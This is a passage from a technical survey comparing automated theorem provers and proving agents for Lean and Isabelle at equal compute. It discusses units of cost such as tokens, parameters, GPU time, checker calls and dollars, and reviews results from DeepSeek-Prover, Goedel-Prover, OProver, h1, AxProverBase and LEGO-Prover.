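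| Unit | What it tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | Step-level search and large models | It omits reading proof states, running Lean and the cost of a larger model |
| Model size × tokens × samples | Small models, and step-level search if only output counts | It omits the same work, and a model may not use all its parameters for each token |
| Accelerator time | Whole-proof sampling | Sampling runs easily in large batches, while a search may wait for Lean |
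| Checker calls | Whole-proof sampling | A complete proof needs one call, while a search needs one per tactic |
| Node expansions | Models that reason at length | Reasoning before a tactic or proof costs nothing extra |

Jiang and colleagues tried the second unit on their algebra benchmark, FATE. They multiplied each model's parameter count by its average output length and number of samples, then chose the number of samples so that every model had about the same total. The pass@k estimator let them do this without running the models again.

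On FATE-M, the easiest of the benchmark's three sets, this reversed the ranking of the two best theorem provers:

| Model | Average output | Score with 64 samples | Samples at equal budget | Score at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 4,600 tokens | 62.7% | 4 | 41.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 6,300 tokens | 48.7% | 64 | 48.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 12,000 tokens | 36.0% | 15 | 28.0% |

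Jiang and colleagues don't count input tokens because the problem statement is much shorter than the output. That is reasonable for the whole-proof models they tested, but it would be a poor approximation for a step-level search, in which the model may read hundreds of tokens to write eight.

Counting total model size is harder to defend. DeepSeek's large model has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Goedel's budget is $32\times6{,}300\times64\approx12.9$ million, in billions of parameters times tokens. By total size, one DeepSeek sample uses $671\times4{,}600\approx3.1$ million, so the budget allows four samples. If only the parameters active for each token are counted, a sample uses $37\times4{,}600\approx0.17$ million, and the budget would allow 75. DeepSeek's model could then use all 64 of its samples and would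 again lead by 62.7% to 48.7%.

The true cost depends on both the active and the total parameter counts. The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic, but the hardware has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Someone running the model on a few rented machines would pay for much capacity that goes unused, whereas a large service can spread that cost over many users.

Accelerator time includes such overhead, but it also depends on how well the search program keeps the processor busy, as with Baldur's sixfold saving. BFS-Prover reduced idle time by running 96 searches at once on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

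Checking proofs in Lean takes a lot of CPU time. Wu and colleagues report about 11 hours of CPU time for each hour of GPU time while their prover searched for training proofs, and BFS-Prover's machines ran 12 searches per GPU. The first ratio partly reflects how many CPUs and GPUs the team had reserved, so it doesn't measure Lean's workload alone.

Counting checker calls has the opposite problem, because some calls involve much more work than others. Checking one step usually means running one tactic, while checking a complete proof can mean running dozens. In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the time limit for checking a complete proof was 300 seconds.

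Node expansions are the best unit for comparing methods that use the same step-level model, but the term has two definitions. In the $N\times S\times T$ notation, one expansion produces $S$ tactics, so 256 expansions at InternLM2.5-StepProver's width of 32 would produce 8,192 tactics. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead define an expansion as one sampled tactic and its check, so 256 expansions produce 256 tactics.

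Combining tokens read and written, model size, GPU time and CPU time into a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each. Researchers who report them separately let readers choose their own weights.

### When an attempt is itself a search

NanoProof, the small prover by Kripner and Straka, has 1 billion parameters and proves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems at "pass@16". Each of the 16 attempts is a tree search of 512 iterations, so the total is

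$$16\times512=8{,}192$$

iterations per problem. At six tactics per iteration and a maximum of 24 tokens per tactic, that allows about 49,000 tactics and 1.2 million tokens. Sixteen attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with reasoning take about 60,000 tokens, a twentieth as many. After multiplying by model size, NanoProof's maximum is still almost three times as large.

NanoProof's evaluation took 11 hours on four GPUs, or about 11 minutes of GPU time per problem.

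Kripner and Straka prefer a unit that also includes training. By their estimate, training and testing NanoProof took $3.8\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, while pretraining BFS-Prover's base model alone took about $7.6\times10^{23}$, or 2,000 times as many. This unit strongly favours small models trained from scratch. It makes sense for a university group that wants to build its own prover, but someone who downloads a finished model does not have to repeat its pretraining. The estimate for NanoProof assumes that the processors ran at maximum speed throughout, so it probably overstates the number of operations. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that it is still an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute.

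DSP+ mixes the units further. Its pass@32 allows 32 attempts, but each attempt samples about 1,500 tactics, for a total of about 48,000, not counting the text of the outlines.

ProofAug, the Isabelle system that uses automated tools to replace the failed parts of a model's complete proof, lies between whole-proof sampling and search in a different way. If the tools cannot prove a small step, ProofAug can discard more of the model's text and try to prove the larger claim that the step supports.

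On `fun_sum_commute`, for instance, a model might correctly split the proof into cases for finite and infinite sets but name the wrong premise in the induction step. Ordinary whole-proof sampling would reject the attempt. ProofAug could keep the case split and the induction, then look for another proof of the failed step. In its basic form, ProofAug uses one sample from the model, the same as a failed whole proof, but it may run the automated tools many times. Its budget therefore looks like that of whole-proof sampling when counted in tokens, but more like that of a search when counted in checker calls or processor time.

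### Sampling and search from the same model

Comparisons that use one model for both methods avoid many of these difficulties. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can write independent whole proofs or take part in a tree search that works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete proof, and Lean checks it.
2. If Lean finds an error, the program cuts the proof off there and adds each correct tactic to a tree of partial proofs.
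3. The program chooses a point in the tree, favouring places where earlier visits led to new proof states.
4. The model receives the partial proof and the current proof state, and writes the rest of the proof.

The search repeats the last three steps until it finds a proof or runs out of samples. It is a hybrid, because the model still writes to the end of the proof each time but can build on a correct beginning. The miniF2F results at equal numbers of samples were:

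| Samples per problem | Independent whole proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Tree search makes no difference at the smallest budget and adds 2.5 percentage points, or six problems, at the largest. Similarly, for an earlier version of the model, from before reinforcement learning, search added 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6 points as the budget grew. The six-problem gain would be statistically significant if search proved everything that sampling proved (p = 0.03, exact McNemar test). If sampling proved even one problem that search missed, p would rise to 0.07.

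Here too, the same number of samples can use different numbers of tokens. A continuation from the middle of a proof is usually shorter than a new proof, so the search may well have generated fewer tokens, but it also had to process the partial proofs and keep track of the tree.

In Vamshi and Yang's experiment, the gain was larger on the harder problems of PutnamBench, where tree search raised the number of problems Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved from 22 to 36.

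*Rango* (2024), a paper on a step-level prover for Rocq, reports the opposite result. Its usual method, rollout search, attempts one proof after another without using information from earlier attempts. With the same model, rollout search proved 6% more theorems than best-first search. Best-first search sampled four tactics per state and stopped when it ran out of time, so the comparison depends on both running time and the number of tactics.

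### Equal node expansions

In a September 2026 study by Ousherovitch and Tewari, proof sampling and tree search could each sample and check 256 tactics per theorem. Both methods used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a general mathematics model, after it was fine-tuned on proofs from Lean's mathematical library. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested them on 458 other theorems from the library whose human proofs have two to five steps.

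In independent sampling, the program builds a proof one tactic at a time and starts again from the theorem if the attempt fails. Best-first search keeps the partial proofs and can return to any of them.

Search ought to help because it can retry a failed step without restarting the proof. Suppose a proof has three steps and the model finds each with probability 0.1. An independent attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, which takes about 1,110 tactics because most attempts fail at the first step. A search that could retry each step until it succeeded would need only 30 on average. The gap grows very quickly with the number of steps.

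Real searches lose much of this advantage because a tactic can be valid without being useful. The search may then spend many expansions on the states that follow before it returns to the right one. In a simplified model by Ousherovitch and Tewari, every wrong tactic costs $\kappa$ expansions, and a budget of $N$ for a proof of $L$ steps is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=L+\frac{N-L}{\kappa}.$$

For a four-step proof with $N=256$ and $\kappa=5$, the effective budget is about 54 expansions.

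The results also depend on how the model was trained. Standard training gives every step of a human proof the same weight. Ousherovitch and Tewari tried two alternatives that give less weight to steps the model would probably find anyway within its budget. One derives the weights from a simplified model of the particular search method. The other divides the budget evenly among the steps. With $\bar K=N/L$ tries per step, a step that the model finds with probability $p$ gets the weight

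$$w=\frac{\bar K p(1-p)^{\bar K-1}}{1-(1-p)^{\bar K}}.$$

With 64 tries per step, a tactic with a probability of 1 in 20 gets a weight of only 0.13, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets 0.97. The proof rates were:

| Training | Independent sampling | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Weights for the particular method | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Equal budget for each step | 25.1% | 26.9% |

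Best-first search led independent sampling by 2.6 percentage points with standard training, but independent sampling led by 1.5 points when each method had its own training. Best-first search led again with the third kind of training. With standard training, depth-first search proved 19.2% and Monte Carlo tree search 20.3%, both less than independent sampling.

The differences between sampling and best-first search are small enough to be due to chance. Ousherovitch and Tewari report paired tests between training methods but not between search methods. The 2.6-point lead is 12 theorems, and it would be statistically significant only if about 30 theorems or fewer were proved by one method but not the other. Changing the training made at least as much difference as changing the search. A comparison that uses one model for both methods can therefore favour the method that suits the model's training.

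This experiment controls more variables than the others, but it covers a narrow range. The theorems have short human proofs, and the program could not find any proof longer than five steps. Search should help most with long proofs, where starting again wastes the most work. The budget of 256 tactics is also far smaller than InternLM2.5-StepProver's 4.9 million. Time limits applied too, so a slow method could fail before using all 256 expansions.

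A second experiment removed the limits on individual theorems and tried budgets of up to 1,024 tactics, but each model had at most 80 hours for the whole test. At 1,024 tactics, only 57 theorems were complete for independent sampling and 56 for best-first search, too few to show how the methods compare at larger budgets.

The independent sampler also sees the proof state after every tactic, unlike Baldur or DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of returning to earlier partial proofs, but not the disadvantage of writing a whole proof without seeing any states.

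Even a blind whole-proof sampler can prove more theorems with the same number of samples if it divides them among equivalent versions of each theorem. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) report this improvement in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* Suppose a model proves the original wording once in 1,000 attempts but one of three rewordings once in 10. Sixty-four attempts at the original have about a 6% chance of producing a proof, while 16 attempts at each of the four versions have at least an 81% chance. Ordinary pass@k can therefore understate what a whole-proof model can do with $k$ samples.

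## Comparing methods that repair proofs or work as agents

A proof assistant usually prints an error message when it rejects a whole proof. Independent sampling doesn't use that message, but many current provers return it to the model and ask for a revised proof. One attempt can then contain several proofs, so provers with the same number of attempts may have used very different amounts of computation.

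### Baldur's repair model

Baldur (First, Rabe, Ringer and Brun) uses a second model trained to repair failed proofs. To produce the training data, the proof-writing model wrote one proof of every training theorem, and Isabelle checked the proofs. Each failure became a training example, with the theorem statement, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message as the input and the human proof as the target.

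Writing one proof and repairing it once if it fails proves 266 more test theorems than writing one proof, or 4.2% of the test set. That comparison favours repair, because it allows two calls to a model instead of one. Baldur's developers therefore also compared the methods at equal numbers of calls, without the preceding file text:

| Model calls per theorem | Independent proofs | With repair | How repair uses the calls |
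|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.4% | 26.2% | One proof, then two successive repairs |
| 16 | 34.8% | 36.3% | Eight proofs, with one repair each |

Repair still has the higher proof rate, but only by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. The smaller difference is about 51 theorems. It would be statistically significant only if no more than about 650 theorems were proved by one method but not the other, and the Baldur paper does not report that number.

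They also trained a repair model that sees the failed proof but not the error message. It proved some additional theorems, but no more than independent sampling did with the same number of calls. The advantage of repair therefore seems to come from Isabelle's error messages, not from the failed proof alone.

Methods that make the same number of calls can differ slightly in compute and time. A repair call has a longer input and cannot start until Isabelle has checked the first proof. But the program removes duplicate proofs before repair, so it may not use all 16 calls. These differences are small compared with the error from counting a proof and its repair as one sample.

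Giving the model the preceding file text helps more than repair does. It raises the proof rate at 16 samples by 6.1 points without additional calls. The repair model does not receive this text, so the experiment does not show whether repair would still help a model that has it. Baldur's developers note that their repair model learned mainly to fix early mistakes, because Isabelle's message describes only the first error in a proof.

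### Several rounds in one attempt

OProver trains its prover to revise proofs. In each round, the model receives the theorem, some verified proofs of similar theorems, its own latest proof and Lean's error messages. One sample in its pass@32 is a complete sequence of rounds, which succeeds if any of its proofs passes. The sequences are independent, so the usual estimator still applies, but $k$ is the number of sequences rather than the number of proofs. The main comparison in *OProver* lists these scores beside those that other provers obtained under their own protocols, and many of those provers write one proof per attempt.

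*OProver* also reports results for a fixed total budget. With $R$ rounds per attempt and $k$ attempts, the budget is $B=R\times k$ proofs, and the reported score is the best over all ways of dividing $B$ between rounds and attempts. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | 32 proofs, no revision | 8 proofs, with revision | 256 proofs, with revision | Headline pass@32 |
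|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 88.4% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 16.5% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| ProofNet | 25.8% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 33.2% |
| ProverBench | 52.0% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| PutnamBench | 7.0% | 6.4% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The paper measures the value of feedback by comparing the first column with the last. Both columns use 32 attempts, but the revising version generates many more proofs. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. On all five benchmarks, eight proofs with revision come within one percentage point of 32 proofs without it, so feedback reduces the number of proofs needed by nearly three quarters. It reduces computation by less because later rounds have longer inputs. Choosing the best division of the budget after seeing the test results also raises the revision scores slightly.

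The headline scores exceed the 256-proof scores on four benchmarks, so the 32 attempts must have allowed more than 256 proofs in total. The total was probably 512, or 16 rounds per attempt, since 16 is the largest number of rounds in the budget experiments.

Long sequences of revisions worked best on four of the benchmarks. On PutnamBench, the hardest, 32 attempts of 8 rounds scored 11.3%, while 16 attempts of 16 rounds scored 10.7%. The difference is only four problems, but fresh starts would plausibly matter more when most attempts take the wrong approach.

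### Self-correction on PutnamBench

Leang and colleagues compare Pythagoras-Prover, which starts afresh each time, with Goedel-Prover-V2, which can revise a failed proof twice. PutnamBench now has 672 problems.

| Prover | Attempts | Maximum number of proofs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correction | 32 | 96 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, self-correction | 184 | 552 | 86 |
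| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 | 32 | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 64 | 64 | 59 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 1,024 | 1,024 | 88 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 2,048 | 2,048 | 93 |

At pass@32, Goedel's model with self-correction solves 57 problems to Pythagoras-Prover's 48, but it has no lead when the two are compared by tokens. The three rounds of self-correction average about 18,400, 21,600 and 23,800 tokens, so 32 full attempts take about 2.0 million tokens per problem. Pythagoras-Prover averages 18,700 tokens per proof and solves 59 problems with 64 attempts at each, or about 1.2 million tokens per problem.

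Leang and colleagues propose yet another unit. A model takes all the earlier text into account when it writes a token, so tokens cost more after a long history of failed proofs. For an input of $m$ tokens and an output of $a$ tokens, they estimate this work as

$$\text{ETC}(m,a)=ma+\frac{a(a+1)}{2}.$$

By this measure, 1,024 attempts by Pythagoras-Prover take slightly less computation than 184 self-correcting attempts by Goedel's model ($1.85\times10^{11}$ against $1.95\times10^{11}$) and solve 88 problems instead of 86. However, Pythagoras-Prover writes about 63% more tokens, 19.2 million per problem against 11.7 million. The formula leaves out the work a model does for every token regardless of what came before. The two provers are probably about equally efficient at this level.

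These results don't isolate the effect of self-correction, because the two models were trained differently. Goedel's model solved 43 problems without self-correction and 57 with it, but with self-correction it could also write three times as many proofs. There is no control in which the same model writes about 100 independent proofs per problem. On miniF2F, self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score at 32 attempts from 88.1% to 90.4%, still below the 91.8% it reaches with 1,024 independent proofs.

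### Counting the cost of failures

An agent is a model that chooses its own next action, such as editing a file, running Lean or searching the library. One attempt by an agent can last for days, so readers can tell very little from "pass@1" about how much work the attempt took. Researchers have therefore started to plot the number of problems solved against the tokens, dollars or time spent.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, define such a curve as follows. Let $c_i$ be the total cost of working on problem $i$, and let $a_i$ be the cost up to the first accepted proof, or infinity if there is none. If the agent may spend at most $B$ per problem, then

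$$\text{solved}(B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_i\le B],\qquad
\text{average cost}(B)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,B),$$

where $\mathbf 1[a_i\le B]$ is 1 if the agent solves problem $i$ within the limit and 0 otherwise.

The average cost includes failures. Suppose an agent solves one problem for \$1 and another for \$4, but spends \$20 on a third without solving it. With a limit of \$5 per problem, the average cost is $(1+4+5)/3\approx\$3.33$. With a limit of \$20, it rises to \$8.33, although the agent still solves only two problems. An average over the successes alone would be \$2.50 in both cases because it would leave out the extra \$15 spent on the third problem.

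A dollar figure also puts different kinds of tokens on one scale. Providers charge up to 100 times as much for an output token as for a cached input token, which the model has already processed and stored. But prices change and include the provider's profit, so a dollar figure should be reported with its date and price list.

### A minimal agent

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents AxProverBase, a simple baseline for more elaborate systems. In each iteration, a general-purpose language model can search Lean's library and the web once, and then writes a complete proof. Lean checks the proof, and a second model call checks that the theorem statement has not changed. After a failure, the model updates a short set of notes and tries again using them and Lean's feedback. One attempt can have up to 50 iterations.

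Requena and colleagues tested which parts matter by adding them one at a time on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the versions at equal numbers of proofs. Independent proofs solved only about 5% of the problems, even with 20 samples. Feedback from Lean brought the largest gain, memory the second largest and search the smallest. The notes worked better than a record of the last five attempts, solving 7% more problems at 20% lower cost.

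With a larger allowance for reasoning, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one attempt per problem. It also solved 24% of FATE-X, the set of advanced algebra problems on which specialised whole-proof models had solved none in 64 attempts. It cost an average of \$12.60 per problem across all its benchmarks, including failures.

Hilbert, a more complex agent that repeatedly splits a theorem into subgoals, solved 55.9% of PutnamBench in one attempt per problem. It used 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. AxProverBase's simpler design doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hilbert combined an older general-purpose model with a specialised prover. AxProverBase could also search the web, where it may have found solutions to old Putnam problems. Requena and colleagues defend the use of web search by arguing that the main difficulty is writing Lean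 that compiles. Web search is reasonable for a practical tool, but it makes the score harder to compare with those of provers that work offline.

### h1 and the cheapest model

The agent h1, which Moalla and colleagues described in October 2026, is also a simple loop, but the model edits a Lean file in small steps. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns the errors and open goals. The model can search the library or test a fragment of a proof at any time. When it submits the file, SafeVerify compares the result with the original statement. If the proof fails, a second model call summarises the progress, and the agent continues until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

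Moalla and colleagues ran h1 and AxProverBase with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the same 100 PutnamBench problems. With a limit of \$20 per problem and proofs by native evaluation excluded, h1 solved 69 and AxProverBase 18. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, the two agents called the model about equally often but used very different tokens:

| Average per problem | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
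| Tokens read | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share of those from the cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Tokens written | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| Cost at list prices | about \$20 | about \$5 |

AxProverBase writes a complete new proof after every failure, whereas h1 changes a few lines and rereads the rest cheaply. h1 used more than twice as many total tokens as AxProverBase but cost about a quarter as much.

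On the full benchmark, the price per solved problem depends heavily on how many problems the user wants solved. Humanfia and Aleph Prover are other agents.

| System | Problems solved of 672 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, four runs | 597 | \$1.47 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | \$1.08 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 642 | \$6.32 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 642 | \$6.63 |
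| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 | \$9.17 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 670 | \$11.44 |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.5 | 670 | \$44.60 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, additional runs | 672 | \$17.86 |
| Aleph Prover | 672 | about \$74 |

Which model is cheapest depends on how many problems the user wants solved, so no single price or proof rate is enough to compare them. DeepSeek's model is by far the cheapest for 598 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly cheaper than GPT-5.5 at 642 problems, but GPT-5.5 is cheaper at 670. On the 100-problem subset, Leanstral 1.5, a model specialised in Lean, was cheapest up to 72 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheapest from there to 99.

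The last few problems are also far more expensive. Solving 670 problems with GPT-5.5 cost about \$6,200. The remaining two took eight more runs each and added about \$5,800, even though PutnamBench's maintainers had corrected one of the statements in the meantime.

Small differences between systems in the table mean little. Moalla and colleagues had to estimate how much of the DeepSeek model's input came from the cache, and Goedel-Architect's result also used a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a single run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% of the problems for \$0.44 each, and h1 reached the same rate for \$0.46. There is little sign that Goedel-Architect's detailed planning either saves or wastes money.

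Methods can rank differently by time than by cost. Numina-Lean-Agent, which combines several models, and h1 with GPT-5.2 both solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. h1 cost \$565 and took 9,636 minutes in total, while Numina-Lean-Agent had a spending limit of \$1,800 and took 3,889 minutes.

### Giving up earlier

Since failures can dominate the cost of an agent, it may pay to abandon hopeless work sooner. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built an agent that splits a theorem into lemmas and proves each with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. After the first two failures, a small statistical model estimates the probability $\hat q$ that the next attempt will succeed and its cost $\hat c$. The agent tries again only if

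$$\hat q-\lambda\hat c>0,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the user cares about cost. Otherwise it discards the current lemmas and makes a new plan. The estimate of $\hat q$ depends on the number of failures, the similarity of the failed proofs and the variety of Lean's errors.

Varying $\lambda$ produces a cost curve. The agent cost 28.2% less than one with a fixed number of attempts per target, averaged over the solve rates that both methods reached. Over 16 random splits of the problems into training and test sets, the saving averaged 24.1%, with a 95% interval from 19.0% to 29.2%.

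Splitting proofs into lemmas matters more than the stopping rule. With lemma splitting, the 8-billion-parameter prover solved 45 of 85 PutnamBench problems, compared with 23 when it sampled 256 whole proofs per problem. But the agent also uses other models, including one with 20 billion parameters that plans the lemmas. Sampling whole proofs from the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 did slightly better than the agent over the same range of costs. That comparison favours the larger model, because Rögnvaldsson and colleagues chose the 85 problems from those the larger model had already solved with self-correction.

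### Learned libraries at equal compute

LEGO-Prover, an agent for Isabelle, collects lemmas in a library as it works, so that it can use them in later proofs. Its developers reported 50.0% on miniF2F, compared with 39.3% for *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, note that such comparisons match the number of iterations but ignore the additional computation that goes into building the library. In their own runs, LEGO-Prover cost between 5 and 16 times as much as the baseline. They then cut its budget to match:

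| Model | Share of the miniF2F test set | LEGO-Prover, full budget | LEGO-Prover, equal cost | *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 25.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 29.0% | 15.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 27.8% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30.6% | 15.3% | 20.8% |

At full budget, LEGO-Prover beats the baseline with four of the five models. At equal cost, it clearly does so only with Llama 3.1. The last two rows cover about 24 problems each, so their differences amount to roughly one problem. LEGO-Prover does better than the baseline in one of the two complete tests and worse in the other. This supports the paper's claim that it does not consistently beat the baseline, but does not show that it is always worse.

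Any gain LEGO-Prover gets from a larger budget does not seem to come from reusing knowledge, even though the larger budget gives its library more time to become useful. In the full-budget runs with Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover put 721 different lemmas from its library into the prompts that led to successful proofs. The proofs often used a lemma once, but at most four of the 721 appeared in more than one proof. With GPT-4o mini, only one of 583 did. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked for lemmas that the model had adapted rather than copied, and found no sign of reuse. The lemmas were usually too specialised to help with another problem.

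### Whole systems or single components

People with theorems to prove have good reason to compare complete systems as their developers run them. They want to know how many theorems a system will prove for a given amount of money or time, and don't need to know how much each part contributes.

Testing one component at a time can give the wrong answer because components depend on each other. When Moalla and colleagues removed any single tool from h1, it solved at most four fewer problems out of 100, so every tool looked dispensable. When they removed all the search and testing tools, the number solved fell from 69 to 49 on the PutnamBench subset. The tools can replace one another, but the model needs at least one of them. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than Gemini 3 Flash inside AxProverBase, but Gemini did better inside h1, solving 69 problems to Claude's 61 at the same spending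 limit. Many of Gemini's failures in AxProverBase came from importing library files that do not exist, which h1 prevents by importing the whole library in advance.

A researcher deciding what to build needs a more controlled test, since gains from a new model can easily be mistaken for gains from a better method. FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent MerLean solved 10 of them and h1 solved 9. With the next model, Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13. That higher score doesn't show that h1 is the better design, because MerLean was slightly ahead when both used the same model. MerLean also proved one theorem about groups in just over three hours, while eleven attempts by h1 with the same model failed, taking 255 hours and costing \$6,000 in total.

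Controlled tests need a strong baseline. The Goedel-Architect paper compares its system with a simpler agent that used the same DeepSeek model and solved 54.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem. h1, also using that model, solved 89.0% of the full benchmark with one attempt per problem. Much of the apparent benefit of Goedel-Architect's design therefore came from comparing it with a weak agent.
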